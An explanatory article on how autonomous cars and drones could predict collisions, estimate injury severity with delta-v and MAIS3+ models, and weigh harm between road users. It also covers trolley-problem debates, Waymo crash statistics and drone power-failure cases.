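# How autonomous cars and drones could estimate the consequences of a crash and weigh harm to people

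## What does it mean for a machine to assess the consequences of a crash?

In an automated car or drone, software makes the moment-to-moment decisions instead of a human driver or pilot. Crash-consequence assessment means estimating, before a collision, who would be injured and how badly under each manoeuvre still open to the vehicle. The estimate matters because vehicles that move among people will sometimes hit something, and hitting a cyclist is much worse than hitting a traffic cone. The subject falls within machine ethics, a young field of artificial intelligence research. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes the field's main concern as how to build autonomous systems that uphold the ethical values of the society around them.

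In one hypothetical case, a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour on a two-way street when a load falls from the lorry ahead and blocks the lane. There is a cyclist on the right and oncoming traffic on the left. The car can brake and perhaps still hit the load, or it can steer to either side. In another hypothetical case, a delivery drone loses power over a town. In the few seconds before it reaches the ground, it could come down on a street with traffic, in a park where people are sitting on the grass, or in a car park. In both cases, the vehicle has to predict what it would hit, estimate how badly that would injure people, and decide which outcome is preferable.

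The car has to predict whether the cyclist will have ridden clear by the time it gets there, and whether the oncoming drivers will brake. The drone has to predict where it will land and whether anyone will be standing there. Estimating how badly people would be hurt is a separate task. The cyclist has no bodywork for protection. The people in the oncoming car do, but the two cars approach each other at their combined speed. The falling drone would hit a parked car's roof before reaching anyone inside, but it could hit someone on the lawn directly.

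These two tasks are largely technical, because their answers can be checked against facts, such as whether the cyclist was in the way and what happened to people in earlier collisions at similar speeds. Deciding which outcome is preferable is an ethical task. Suppose that braking would probably break the passenger's wrist, while swerving would carry a small chance of killing the cyclist. Sensor readings cannot determine which the car should do, so a person has to supply the judgement, even when it seems obvious. Charisi and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle known as Cake or Death, in which an artificial agent is unsure whether the ethical act is to kill people or to bake them a cake. The answer is obvious to people, but a machine has no common sense about right and wrong unless somebody builds it in.

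The technical and ethical parts of assessing a crash overlap. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe a planner that weighs injury to everyone on the road. They call calculating collision probabilities "mainly a technical task" but add that estimating harm already raises ethical questions.

### From sensors to steering

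*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes automated driving as a closed loop in which the vehicle senses its surroundings, plans, acts, and starts again. Prediction is important enough here to count as its own stage, so the stages are sensing, prediction, planning and control.

Sensing turns raw signals into a picture of the surroundings. The robotaxi company Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. It matches the results against a detailed map to find the car's exact position. The software then identifies nearby objects, such as pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. It predicts many possible paths for each moving object, taking into account the object's type, since a cyclist moves differently from a car. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, typically predicts up to about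 8 seconds ahead. According to Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*, Zoox's software recalculates the predictions every tenth of a second. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 1.4 metres in that time.

Planning produces a trajectory, which is a path together with the speed at each point on it. Two trajectories can follow the same line towards the fallen load, but if one arrives at 45 kilometres per hour and the other at 15, the results for the passenger are very different. In the simulations that Cavaleri and colleagues ran, a trajectory is a list of states at intervals of 0.1 seconds, each holding the car's position, rotation and speed.

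A car can follow an unlimited number of trajectories, so many planners compare only a sample. *RACP* (2024), a paper on planning under uncertainty, describes a typical method. The planner combines holding the present speed, accelerating or yielding with keeping the lane, changing lane or nudging to one side. It draws smooth curves from the car's present state to the end state of each combination, discards the invalid curves, assigns a penalty to each of the rest, and selects the trajectory with the lowest penalty.

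The planner in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) keeps at most 40 candidates per scene, and about 15 on average, after rejecting those that break limits on speed, acceleration, curvature and the like. It then scores each one by adding up four terms with fixed weights: 100 for collision, 10 for clearance from other traffic, 1 for progress and 1 for comfort. Choosing those weights already involves a judgment about how much delay or discomfort is worth accepting to avoid a crash. But none of the terms measures injury, and a planner would need such a measure to assess the consequences of a crash.

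The machine has to keep repeating this scoring because its predictions become outdated as soon as somebody brakes or steps off a kerb. The open-source planner FrenetiX computes a new trajectory at every control cycle, even when the previous one would still work. Low-level controllers then turn the current trajectory into throttle and steering commands.

Drones can use the same chain. In experiments for *Muninn* (2026), a small quadcopter in an indoor arena received a new three-dimensional trajectory ten times a second. Its onboard controller received position commands a hundred times a second, which followed the latest plan until the next one arrived. If the drone over the town loses its motors but keeps its computer, the same loop could in principle keep running. The only candidates would be the landing points the drone could still reach, and a drone that simply drops would have no candidates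 to compare.

The four stages are jobs, and a working robotaxi need not have separate software for each. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that both predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate onboard layer verifies those trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. Neither post mentions a step that grades collisions by the injury they would cause. Waymo also trains its driving model in simulation with rewards and penalties, so a trade-off that is explicitly set at 100 against 1 in a research planner may be implicit in Waymo's training, where it is harder to find and debate.

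### Harm, risk and injury grades

From here on, harm means the estimated injury to a person if a given collision happens. Geisslinger and colleagues rate it from 0, for a collision that injures nobody, to 1, for the greatest possible harm. Their planner calculates harm from the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle of collision and the part of the vehicle that takes the impact.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm. If a trajectory has a 2 per cent chance of a collision with harm 0.5, its risk is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

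The probability comes from several kinds of uncertainty. In *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) list noisy sensors with limited range, areas hidden from view, mistakes in classifying and locating objects, and not knowing what other people intend to do. The planner that followed in 2022 models only the last. A neural network predicts the most likely path for each road user, with a bell-shaped spread of probability around it, and the planner calculates how likely the car is to overlap with that road user at each moment.

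One trajectory may endanger the same cyclist at several moments. These dangers are not independent, since a cyclist who has drifted towards the car at one moment will probably still be close at the next, so adding them up would count one danger many times. The planner therefore takes the highest value. If the product of probability and harm is 0.004, 0.01 and 0.007 at three successive steps, the cyclist's risk for the whole trajectory is 0.01.

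The planner treats possible collisions with different road users as independent and combines their risks. For example, risks of 0.01 and 0.02 give 1 − (0.99 × 0.98) = 0.0298, slightly less than their sum. The planner makes this calculation only for the automated car. The car's software can estimate the car's own possible collisions with everybody nearby, but it has much less information for estimating a collision between two other people.

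Every planner has to allow some risk. If a car's planner ruled out every trajectory with any chance of a collision, the car would never leave the kerb. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

In the 2022 planner, Geisslinger and colleagues measure harm as the probability of a MAIS3+ outcome, meaning that a person's worst injury is serious, critical or fatal. Doctors grade each injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, from 1 for minor to 6 for the gravest, and a person's MAIS (the M stands for "maximum") is the grade of their worst injury. A harm of 0.5 is therefore roughly an even chance that the collision leaves the person at least seriously injured. The risk of 0.01 in the example is a one-in-a-hundred chance of such an injury.

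The same collision harms some people far more than others. A vulnerable road user is a person without a vehicle body around them, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. The 2022 planner uses one statistical model of harm for these people and another for people in cars and trucks.

### What a harm scale already decides

Somebody has to choose what goes into a harm score between 0 and 1. A scale built on MAIS3+ puts a serious injury from which the person recovers in the same class as a death, so a crash almost sure to cause either scores close to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues did this on purpose, because they did not want to judge whether death or a lifelong disability is worse. In the 2021 paper, they had gone further and argued that such questions become obsolete in practice, since no vehicle can predict whether a given person will die or survive with serious injuries. That is a good reason to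 use a coarse grade, but it does not make the grade neutral. Anyone who thinks death is much worse than a broken thigh would want even a poor estimate of the chance of death to affect the score.

Other ways of building the scale involve other value judgements. Economists sometimes put a monetary value on a life, which would let a planner weigh injuries against property damage. The 2021 paper rejects this as a basis for decisions because it would violate human dignity under Germany's ethics code for automated driving. Health researchers compare treatments by the years of healthy life they add. This method would systematically favour the young and healthy, and the German code rules out age as a ground for the decision. The 2022 planner leaves out property, age and gender. Leaving out property is also a value judgement, since it means a drone should always choose a car park with no people in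 it over an occupied lawn, however much the parked cars are worth.

Multiplying probability by harm also assumes that two risks are equivalent whenever the product is the same. A 1 per cent chance of harm 1, a 2 per cent chance of harm 0.5 and a 10 per cent chance of harm 0.1 all give a risk of 0.01. Many people would not regard a small chance of the worst outcome as equivalent to a larger chance of a slight one, and the arithmetic does not show that they are wrong.

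An assessment of a crash also depends on whose injuries count. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), much of the work on motion planning uses "risk" to mean potential harm to the automated vehicle itself. Under that definition, the cyclist in the opening example matters mainly as a hazard to the car. The paper proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all the road users in a scene. In practice, the car's software has no count of the people in the oncoming vehicle, so a scale that assigns one harm value to each road user gives a lone driver the same weight as a family of five.

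### Dilemmas and ordinary driving

A dilemma situation is one in which every available action will probably harm someone. The car is therefore in a dilemma only if braking would also injure someone, and the drone is not in one if the car park is empty and within reach. Philosophers use the word more broadly. Charisi and colleagues define a dilemma as a choice between two options that each violate at least one "considered judgment", a common-sense agreement about what is good or bad in a particular case.

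The best-known example is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. It asks whether to divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people to one where it will kill one. The problem has dominated public discussion of automated cars, though it fits them badly. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that the deaths in the trolley problem are certain, whereas a car's software has to work with probabilities. The problem also offers only two options, while a car can choose from a continuous range of trajectories. Many versions leave out how the situation arose, though it may matter morally whether a pedestrian ran out against a red light or was crossing on green.

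In their own example, an automated car is driving between a cyclist and a truck, and there is no emergency. Moving towards the truck puts more of the risk on the people in the car, because the truck is so much heavier, while moving towards the cyclist puts more of it on the cyclist. Probably nobody will be injured on that stretch of road, but the planner still has to choose a position in the lane, and any position divides the risk between the cyclist and the people in the car.

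## Why would a car or drone need to do this instead of simply braking or landing?

Many engineers would say it does not need to, because a car that keeps to a safe speed, stays in its lane, obeys traffic rules and brakes early will never have to choose whom to hit. David Twohig, who once headed Waymo's future vehicle department, made this argument in a video interview covered by Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). He said journalists and philosophers discuss the trolley problem but engineers do not, because they design the car never to react too late, as a human driver might. Volvo Autonomous Solutions, the Volvo Group's self-driving truck business, also rejects the trolley problem as unrealistic.

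A car that is already moving slowly can often avoid a crash simply by braking. On a dry road, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 12 metres to stop once its brakes are fully on. At 30 kilometres per hour it needs a little over 4. If a child steps out 8 metres ahead, only the slower car can stop in time. Driving more slowly ten seconds earlier would therefore prevent many of the situations that look like ethical problems in the last second.

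In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (2021), Martinho, Herber and colleagues reviewed 86 business and technical reports from 29 companies with permits to test automated cars in California. They found no case in which a car had to choose between victims. To deal with blind spots, which often cause emergencies, the companies proposed radar and lower speeds. More generally, they relied on clear legal rules, crash-avoidance software and data recorders that would speed up investigations. Intel wrote that its safety model would always brake in time for a pedestrian unless the pedestrian was running "super-humanly fast".

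Martinho and colleagues call this a strategy of lowest liability risk and recount a legal argument that helps explain it. A manufacturer that programs a car to swerve towards the smaller of two groups has targeted the people in that group, and a court could award punitive damages for intentional conduct. A manufacturer whose car is programmed to try to avoid every collision faces the least liability, even if the attempt fails and more people die. Martinho and colleagues warn that the argument simplifies the law, but it is still a reason not to treat the industry's preference for braking as proof that braking is always safest.

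The companies did not claim that crashes would disappear, and Toyota wrote that no automated system was likely to prevent them entirely. Nuro, which builds delivery vehicles that carry no people, wrote that in an unavoidable collision its vehicle could put the safety of humans ahead of its cargo. That is an easy comparison of crash consequences. The companies wrote all these documents for investors, customers and regulators, so the documents are better evidence of what the companies wanted to say than of what their software did.

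Some of the companies' promises were also narrower than they sound. Intel's model is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but other people can still cause one. Martinho and colleagues cite an example from the transport researcher Noah Goodall, in which an automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The car will hit the bus if it brakes and the side of the bridge if it swerves, so it has two collisions to compare even though it did nothing wrong.

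### What the robotaxi crash record counts

The best independent evidence on how often robotaxis crash comes from a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It found that robotaxis had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, based on data through the end of 2024. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports the same figure, but Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* gives roughly 65 per cent and says the figure is for last year.

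In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which American regulators require from companies running automated vehicles. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or occurred while a person was driving, along with two that had no usable description, which left 736.

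Many of these were scrapes that an ordinary driver would never report. The three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and kept both groups. Waymo cars were in 89 of these 159 crashes, and in 64 of those 89 there was no human driver in the car. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its mileage.

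The 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. Both rates exclude motorways. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher in Austin, but Waymo had just two crashes there.

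The table gives some of the results by type of crash. A ratio of 1 would mean that Waymo cars and human drivers crashed equally often per mile. The last column gives the range of ratios that are plausible given the data.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Ran into the back of another vehicle | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
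| Hit from behind by another vehicle | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

These results support part of Twohig's case, because a car that seldom causes a crash will seldom put itself in a dilemma. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor to only 5 of the 64 crashes, and possibly to 5 more. It was standing still in 28 of the 64.

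But the car was not mainly to blame for the other 54 crashes, and nobody recorded whether it had a choice of collisions in any of them. The number of dilemmas among the 64 could be zero or several. A falling crash rate does not show how many there were, because good driving removes the avoidable crashes first. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 5 of them unavoidable. If automation prevents 68 of the avoidable ones, the unavoidable 5 make up about 16 per cent of those that remain. Claims Journal (2020) reported an IIHS analysis of more than 5,000 crashes, which warned that cameras and radar could not eliminate every kind of driver error.

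We can learn even less about deaths from the record. No automated vehicle in the data was in a fatal crash, but at the human rate, 50 million miles would produce only about one. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having none. The injury figures also need some care, because although Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, nearly half of its cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside who could be injured.

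A lower total can also hide a change in who gets hurt. In a 2025 review article in *Enter Technico*, Jan Hölzer, an ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, writes that a system built to minimise the number of crashes might shift danger from people in vehicles to vulnerable road users. Three cyclist crashes are far too few to show whether that has happened at Waymo.

### Braking and keeping to the lane also divide risk

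Braking hard to protect people in front of the car can endanger people behind it. At 50 kilometres per hour, a driver who takes one second to react travels about 14 metres before touching the brake. If that driver is following more closely than this and can brake only as hard as the car in front, the two will collide. In the example of the load that falls from a lorry, full braking might spare the passenger a broken wrist but cause a motorcyclist to hit the back of the car. With gentler braking, the car might hit the load at low speed but leave the motorcyclist room to stop. To choose well how hard to brake, the planner needs an estimate of both injuries.

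Sudden stops already hurt people. Engadget cites a TechCrunch report that test drivers at Waymo and Zoox suffered sprains and whiplash, most often because the car braked sharply, in many cases for debris that was not there. In the IIHS data, other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven cars, so there is no sign that cautious braking has made such crashes more common overall. However, the confidence interval for that ratio just includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance, and the study did not examine what happened behind the car each time it braked.

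Stopping can also put people at risk. An automated vehicle's fallback is to bring itself to a stop that is meant to be safe, which engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to Engadget, a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road in the Chinese city of Wuhan. An opinion piece on Streetsblog points out that crash statistics leave out robotaxis that block a cycle lane or an ambulance. A stopped car creates a risk for a cyclist who has to swing into traffic to get around it.

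A car cannot rule out every emergency by driving cautiously, because a vehicle that accepts no risk cannot move, which is the freezing robot problem. Mobileye, the Intel company behind the driving model, proposed that a car should pass parked vehicles slowly enough to stop for a child who runs out. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and strong brakes, a car can stop in time from about 27 kilometres per hour if the child appears 5 metres ahead, 15 if it is 2 metres and 10 if it is 1 metre. If the child may step out directly in front of the bumper, no speed above zero is slow enough. Somebody has to decide which of these cases the car should guard against and accept the risk of the rest. Some planners set an explicit maximum acceptable risk, which they exceed only if no better trajectory exists.

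Cars most often face this choice when there is no emergency, such as when overtaking a cyclist on a two-way street. Suppose a car passes midway between the cyclist and oncoming traffic, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting the cyclist and the same chance of hitting an oncoming car. If the harm would be 0.6 for the cyclist and 0.2 for the other car's driver, multiplying each harm by its chance gives risks of 0.6 and 0.2 per 100,000, or 0.8 in total.

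Suppose the car moves a little away from the cyclist, halving the chance of hitting the cyclist but doubling the chance of hitting the oncoming car. The two risks become 0.3 and 0.4, so the total falls from 0.8 to 0.7, but the chance of any collision rises from 2 to 2.5 in 100,000. A planner that only counts crashes would stay in the middle, while one that weighs injuries would move over. Moving over doubles the risk to the oncoming driver, who has done nothing. The traffic rules may permit both positions, in which case following them doesn't settle the choice. Waiting behind the cyclist avoids the choice for a while, but it causes delay and may lead impatient drivers to overtake them both.

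People seem to care about more than the number of collisions. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving*, an essay by the ethicist Michael Haiden, describes a survey by researchers at his university in Ingolstadt. The researchers asked people in Germany where an automated car should drive between two other vehicles, and told them that any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest chance of a crash, and a follow-up study found that most people understood this. Respondents still moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, even when they imagined themselves as the automated car's passenger. The survey does not prove them right, but it suggests that few people would see the middle of the gap as the obviously neutral place to drive.

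### Must society decide whom to save?

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair disagree with Twohig. In their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, they argue that accidents are a normal part of road traffic and that regulators should decide in advance what cars do in them. They write that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill".

Paulo and Kirchmair start from two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a bystander can save five people by pulling a switch to divert the trolley. In the other, the only way to save them is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In a study the book cites, about 90 per cent of people accepted pulling the switch and about 10 per cent accepted the push. Paulo and Kirchmair apply the same distinction to cars. They imagine an empty self-driving car whose brakes fail as it approaches five pedestrians, and a tiny automated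 car with one passenger that could be steered into its path to stop it. They conclude that a car may turn away from a larger group towards a smaller one, but that nobody may use the passenger as a barrier.

Hölzer reviewed the book from an engineer's point of view, adding an engineer called Technico to its debate between two invented professors, Principia and Skeptico. He accepts much of the book's discussion of public debate, but objects to the step from trolley cases to rules for cars. Philosophers have never agreed on why it is acceptable to divert the trolley with a switch but not to push someone in front of it. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the contrast famous, later gave up the view that a bystander may pull the switch.

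Hölzer also questions the evidence for the book's central finding, that most people want to save the larger group. Paulo and Kirchmair cite a study by Bigman and Gray in which people could choose to treat both groups equally. They report that 81.6 per cent still preferred to save more lives and 17.9 per cent chose equality. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary material and found that they appear to have swapped the two figures, which he presents as a possible misreading that needs clarifying. If he is right, the book loses one of its main pieces of evidence.

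Hölzer's technical argument is that swerving is much less predictable than the trolley's switch. Other drivers may react unexpectedly, the car may not have detected everybody, and if it leaves the road it may lose grip or roll over. Present systems cannot reliably tell a person's age or gender, and cannot always count the people in front of them. Hölzer concludes that braking must be the default in a crash. He adds that real dilemmas would mostly arise because somebody broke the traffic rules, and that it seems wrong to make law-abiding people suffer for this. He discloses that he works on automated driving ethics for Mercedes-Benz, and writes that the views are his own. Braking by default would suit a manufacturer, for the liability reasons above, but that does not weaken his points about uncertainty.

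I find no way to apply even his default without some estimate of harm.

Hölzer relies on a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping, which allows a car to swerve only if this is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and for other road users. The car must also not hit anyone in its new path or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage. To apply the first condition, the software has to compare the likely consequences of swerving with those of braking. Hölzer asks how to weigh injuries of different severity, and how much harm a car may cause to people in the next lane to save a life in its own lane.

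The two sides are therefore closer than they seem. A regulator that makes braking the default is making the kind of decision Paulo and Kirchmair call for, since in a few cases the rule will leave a larger group in danger. Hölzer has the stronger argument about emergencies, where the car has too little information to pick out victims with any confidence. But braking by default doesn't help with the cyclist, because the car is choosing its position in normal traffic and has no crash to brake for.

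### Why a drone cannot simply stop

Braking is a reasonable default for cars because a stationary car is usually less dangerous than a moving one. A drone with rotors, however, needs power even to hover. Landing is its nearest equivalent to braking, but a controlled landing requires working motors, enough charge and a clear patch of ground. After a complete power failure, the drone will come down even if no one has planned where.

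*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone flying above a football stadium during a match with only a few seconds of battery left. It can crash into the stadium and hurt spectators or players, or climb above 500 feet (about 150 metres) and collide with a small aircraft carrying passengers. A rule against harming anyone, taken literally, excludes both options, while a rule to cause the least harm needs numbers that the example does not supply.

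A small drone that falls into a packed stand will almost certainly hit someone, but probably only one or two people. A collision with the aircraft could kill everyone on board, and the wreckage could land on the same crowd. If the collision is certain, as in the example, climbing looks like the worse choice. If the aircraft is only nearby, a collision is much less likely, but climbing still achieves little because the battery will run out anyway and the drone will then fall from a greater height, perhaps onto the crowd.

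The example also leaves out the option of aiming for an empty part of the pitch, which is far better than either published option if the drone can still steer. A football pitch covers about 7,000 square metres and holds 22 players and a referee, or roughly one person per 300 square metres. To choose a spot, the software needs data on where people are, how far the drone can still travel and how accurately it can come down.

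A parachute would make the impact gentler. A 2-kilogram drone that hits the ground at 20 metres per second carries 400 joules of energy, but at 5 metres per second it carries only 25. However, a parachute needs time to open, so it may be useless close to the ground. It also lets the drone drift with the wind. A descent from 100 metres at 5 metres per second takes 20 seconds, and a wind of the same speed would carry the drone about 100 metres in that time. That could take it off the pitch and into the stand, or out of the stadium and onto a road, where even a soft landing on a windscreen could cause a crash.

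A planned landing site removes more of the problem if the drone can reach it. An operator can choose a route with open ground always in range, keep enough charge in reserve to get there, and avoid stadiums on match days. This is the drone version of Twohig's argument, and it is a good one for a battery that runs down slowly. It does not cover a motor that fails without warning, or a site where people have gathered since the operator last checked. An operator who chooses a car park over the lawn beside it as the emergency site has also compared the consequences of coming down in each place, but before take-off, with more time to think.

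## How does a car estimate the harm of a collision before it happens?

A car's software can estimate the harm of a collision by predicting how fast everyone would be moving at impact and comparing that with what happened to people in earlier crashes. Engineers have not always tied the estimate to real injuries. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), Noah Goodall describes a 2015 Google patent in which a truck blocks an automated car's view of a traffic light. The car could move into the left lane to see better, at a small risk of a crash. The patent gives a collision with an oncoming vehicle a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 per cent, for a penalty of 2. If the car planned to turn right at the light, moving left would certainly interfere with the turn, which carries a penalty of 50.

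Planners still multiply probability by consequence in this way. The weak point is the 20,000, because researchers can't use crash records to check whether it should have been 10,000 or 200,000. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) instead uses the chance of a serious injury, which researchers can check against those records.

### Candidate trajectories and predicted positions

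Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), explains the Munich planner in the most detail. The planner starts from a reference path, which follows the centre of the lanes to the destination. It describes every location by its distance along this path and its distance to one side of it. It samples trajectories by combining several sideways positions with several speeds that the car could reach 2 seconds later. Five positions and seven speeds, for example, would give 35 trajectories.

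Geisslinger tried planning more than 2 seconds ahead, but this took more computing time and did not significantly improve the driving. Two seconds covers an emergency stop from 50 kilometres per hour on a dry road, which takes about 1.7 seconds once the brakes are fully on. The same stop from 100 kilometres per hour takes about 3.5 seconds, so the planner could not compare the outcomes of different ways of braking.

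A neural network called Wale-Net predicts where other road users will be. It uses up to 2 seconds of a road user's past positions, the past positions of others nearby and an image of the road layout. For every tenth of a second ahead, it produces five numbers that define a bell-shaped probability distribution over the road user's position. Two give the expected position, two give how widely the true position may vary in each direction, and the fifth gives how strongly the variations in the two directions are correlated.

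During training, the network incurs a large penalty when somebody turns up where it had placed little probability. This discourages false confidence, which would lead the planner to assign almost no risk to a collision that was about to happen. Geisslinger also trained the network on histories of different lengths, so that it can make a prediction as soon as the car detects somebody. These early predictions are based on little data. Tolksdorf (2026) warns that a car that detects a pedestrian late may mispredict the person's path and so make the wrong decision about whether to intervene.

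### The probability of a collision

To find the probability of a collision at a given moment, the planner places the outline of its own car at its planned position and adds up all the probability that lies under the outline:

p = ∫∫ f(x, y) dx dy

Here x and y are coordinates on the road, f is the height of the hill at each position, and the sum runs over the rectangle that the car would occupy. The planner uses three hills for each vehicle, at its centre, front and rear, to account for its length.

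Suppose the car is overtaking a cyclist and the predicted gap between them is 1.2 metres. The cyclist's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, so the true position will be within half a metre of the prediction about two-thirds of the time. To hit the car, the cyclist would have to drift 1.2 metres towards it, or 2.4 standard deviations. The chance of that is about 0.8 per cent. With a gap of 1.5 metres, it falls to about 0.1 per cent. With the original gap but a standard deviation of only 0.3 metres, it falls to about 0.003 per cent. Reducing the uncertainty in the prediction can therefore lower the estimated risk more than widening the gap does, even though the car drives exactly as before.

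The method counts a collision only if the two outlines overlap at that moment, so it leaves out positions on the far side of the car, which the cyclist could have reached only by going through it. Geisslinger accepted this error to save computing time. The error hardly matters in the overtaking example, because the cyclist would have to drift more than 3 metres to reach the far side.

A faster way to calculate the probability of a collision can be less accurate. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the Munich formulas for harm but calculates the probability differently. Its software sets the probability to 0 unless the outlines of the two road users overlap at their predicted positions. If they overlap, it measures the distance between the car and the other road user's expected position in standard deviations and converts this into a probability, which is 1 at zero distance,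 about 0.61 at one standard deviation and about 0.14 at two.

This shortcut avoids a lot of calculation for distant road users. But in the overtaking example, the predicted outlines do not overlap at either 1.2 or 1.5 metres, so it gives a probability of 0 for both. A planner that relied on it would not rate the wider gap as safer, although choosing how much room to leave a cyclist is one of the main uses of a risk estimate.

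### How hard the collision is for each person

The next step is to estimate how badly the collision would hurt each person. The Munich planner does this mainly from delta-v, the change in a vehicle's or person's velocity during the collision. Researchers have used delta-v since the 1970s. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) cites a comparison in which two other common measures of crash severity did not predict injuries significantly better.

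For road user A in a collision with road user B, the formula is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m_A and m_B are the masses of the two colliding objects, v_A and v_B are their speeds just before impact, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one relative to the other. For two cars travelling at 15 and 10 metres per second, this is 5 metres per second if they are going the same way (α = 0°), about 18 if they meet at a right angle, and 25 if they meet head-on (α = 180°). The fraction in front divides the change in velocity between them, so the lighter one's velocity changes more.

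If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 1,000-kilogram car at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), their relative speed is 15 metres per second. The heavier car's delta-v is 1,000/2,500 × 15 = 6 metres per second, and the lighter car's is 1,500/2,500 × 15 = 9 metres per second.

These results follow from the conservation of momentum, if the two cars stay together after the impact. The moving car has a momentum of 1,500 × 15 = 22,500 kilogram-metres per second. Dividing this by the combined mass of 2,500 kilograms gives a shared speed of 9 metres per second, so the heavier car slows by 6 metres per second and the lighter one speeds up by 9. If the cars bounced apart, both changes would be larger.

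If the 1,500-kilogram car instead hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's delta-v is 1,500/1,575 × 10, or about 9.5 metres per second, while the car's is only about 0.5. Reducing the car's mass to 1,000 kilograms would only lower the pedestrian's delta-v to 9.3, but halving the car's speed would halve it. The pedestrian's delta-v therefore depends almost entirely on how much the car can slow down before the impact.

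### From delta-v to the chance of a serious injury

The planner converts delta-v into harm with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of a MAIS3+ outcome, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The coefficient c₀ sets where the curve begins to rise, c₁ sets how steeply harm increases with delta-v, and c_area adjusts for which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated these coefficients separately for people in vehicles and people without protection, using the Crash Report Sampling System, a database of American crashes kept by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

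In the crash data, side impacts were worse on the driver's side than on the passenger side, because every moving car has a driver while the passenger seat is often empty. A planner using these results unchanged would treat the passenger side as the better place to hit a car, even when somebody was sitting there. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore used the same curve for both sides. This makes the estimate slightly less accurate on average, but it stops the planner from treating a passenger as less likely to be hurt than a driver.

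The following examples use illustrative coefficients, not those of the Munich planner. For people in cars, c₀ is 6 and c₁ is 0.25; for pedestrians, c₀ is 4 and c₁ is 0.3. To keep the sums short, c_area is 0. For the people in the lighter car, the exponent is 6 − (0.25 × 9) = 3.75. Since e^3.75 is about 42.5, their harm is 1/(1 + 42.5), or about 0.023, so each of them would have about a 2.3 per cent chance of at least a serious injury in such a collision.

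For comparison, the last column of the table shows the chance of death according to two published curves that *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* uses. The first, based on 2,127 pedestrians in German crashes between 1999 and 2007, is 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v)), where v is the car's impact speed in kilometres per hour. The second, applied here to people in cars, is (Δv/71)⁴, with delta-v in miles per hour.

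| Who | Delta-v (m/s) | Illustrative harm (chance of MAIS3+) | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the 1,500 kg car that hits the other car | 6.0 | 0.011 | 0.0013 |
| People in the stationary 1,000 kg car | 9.0 | 0.023 | 0.0065 |
| Pedestrian | 9.5 | 0.24 | 0.025 |
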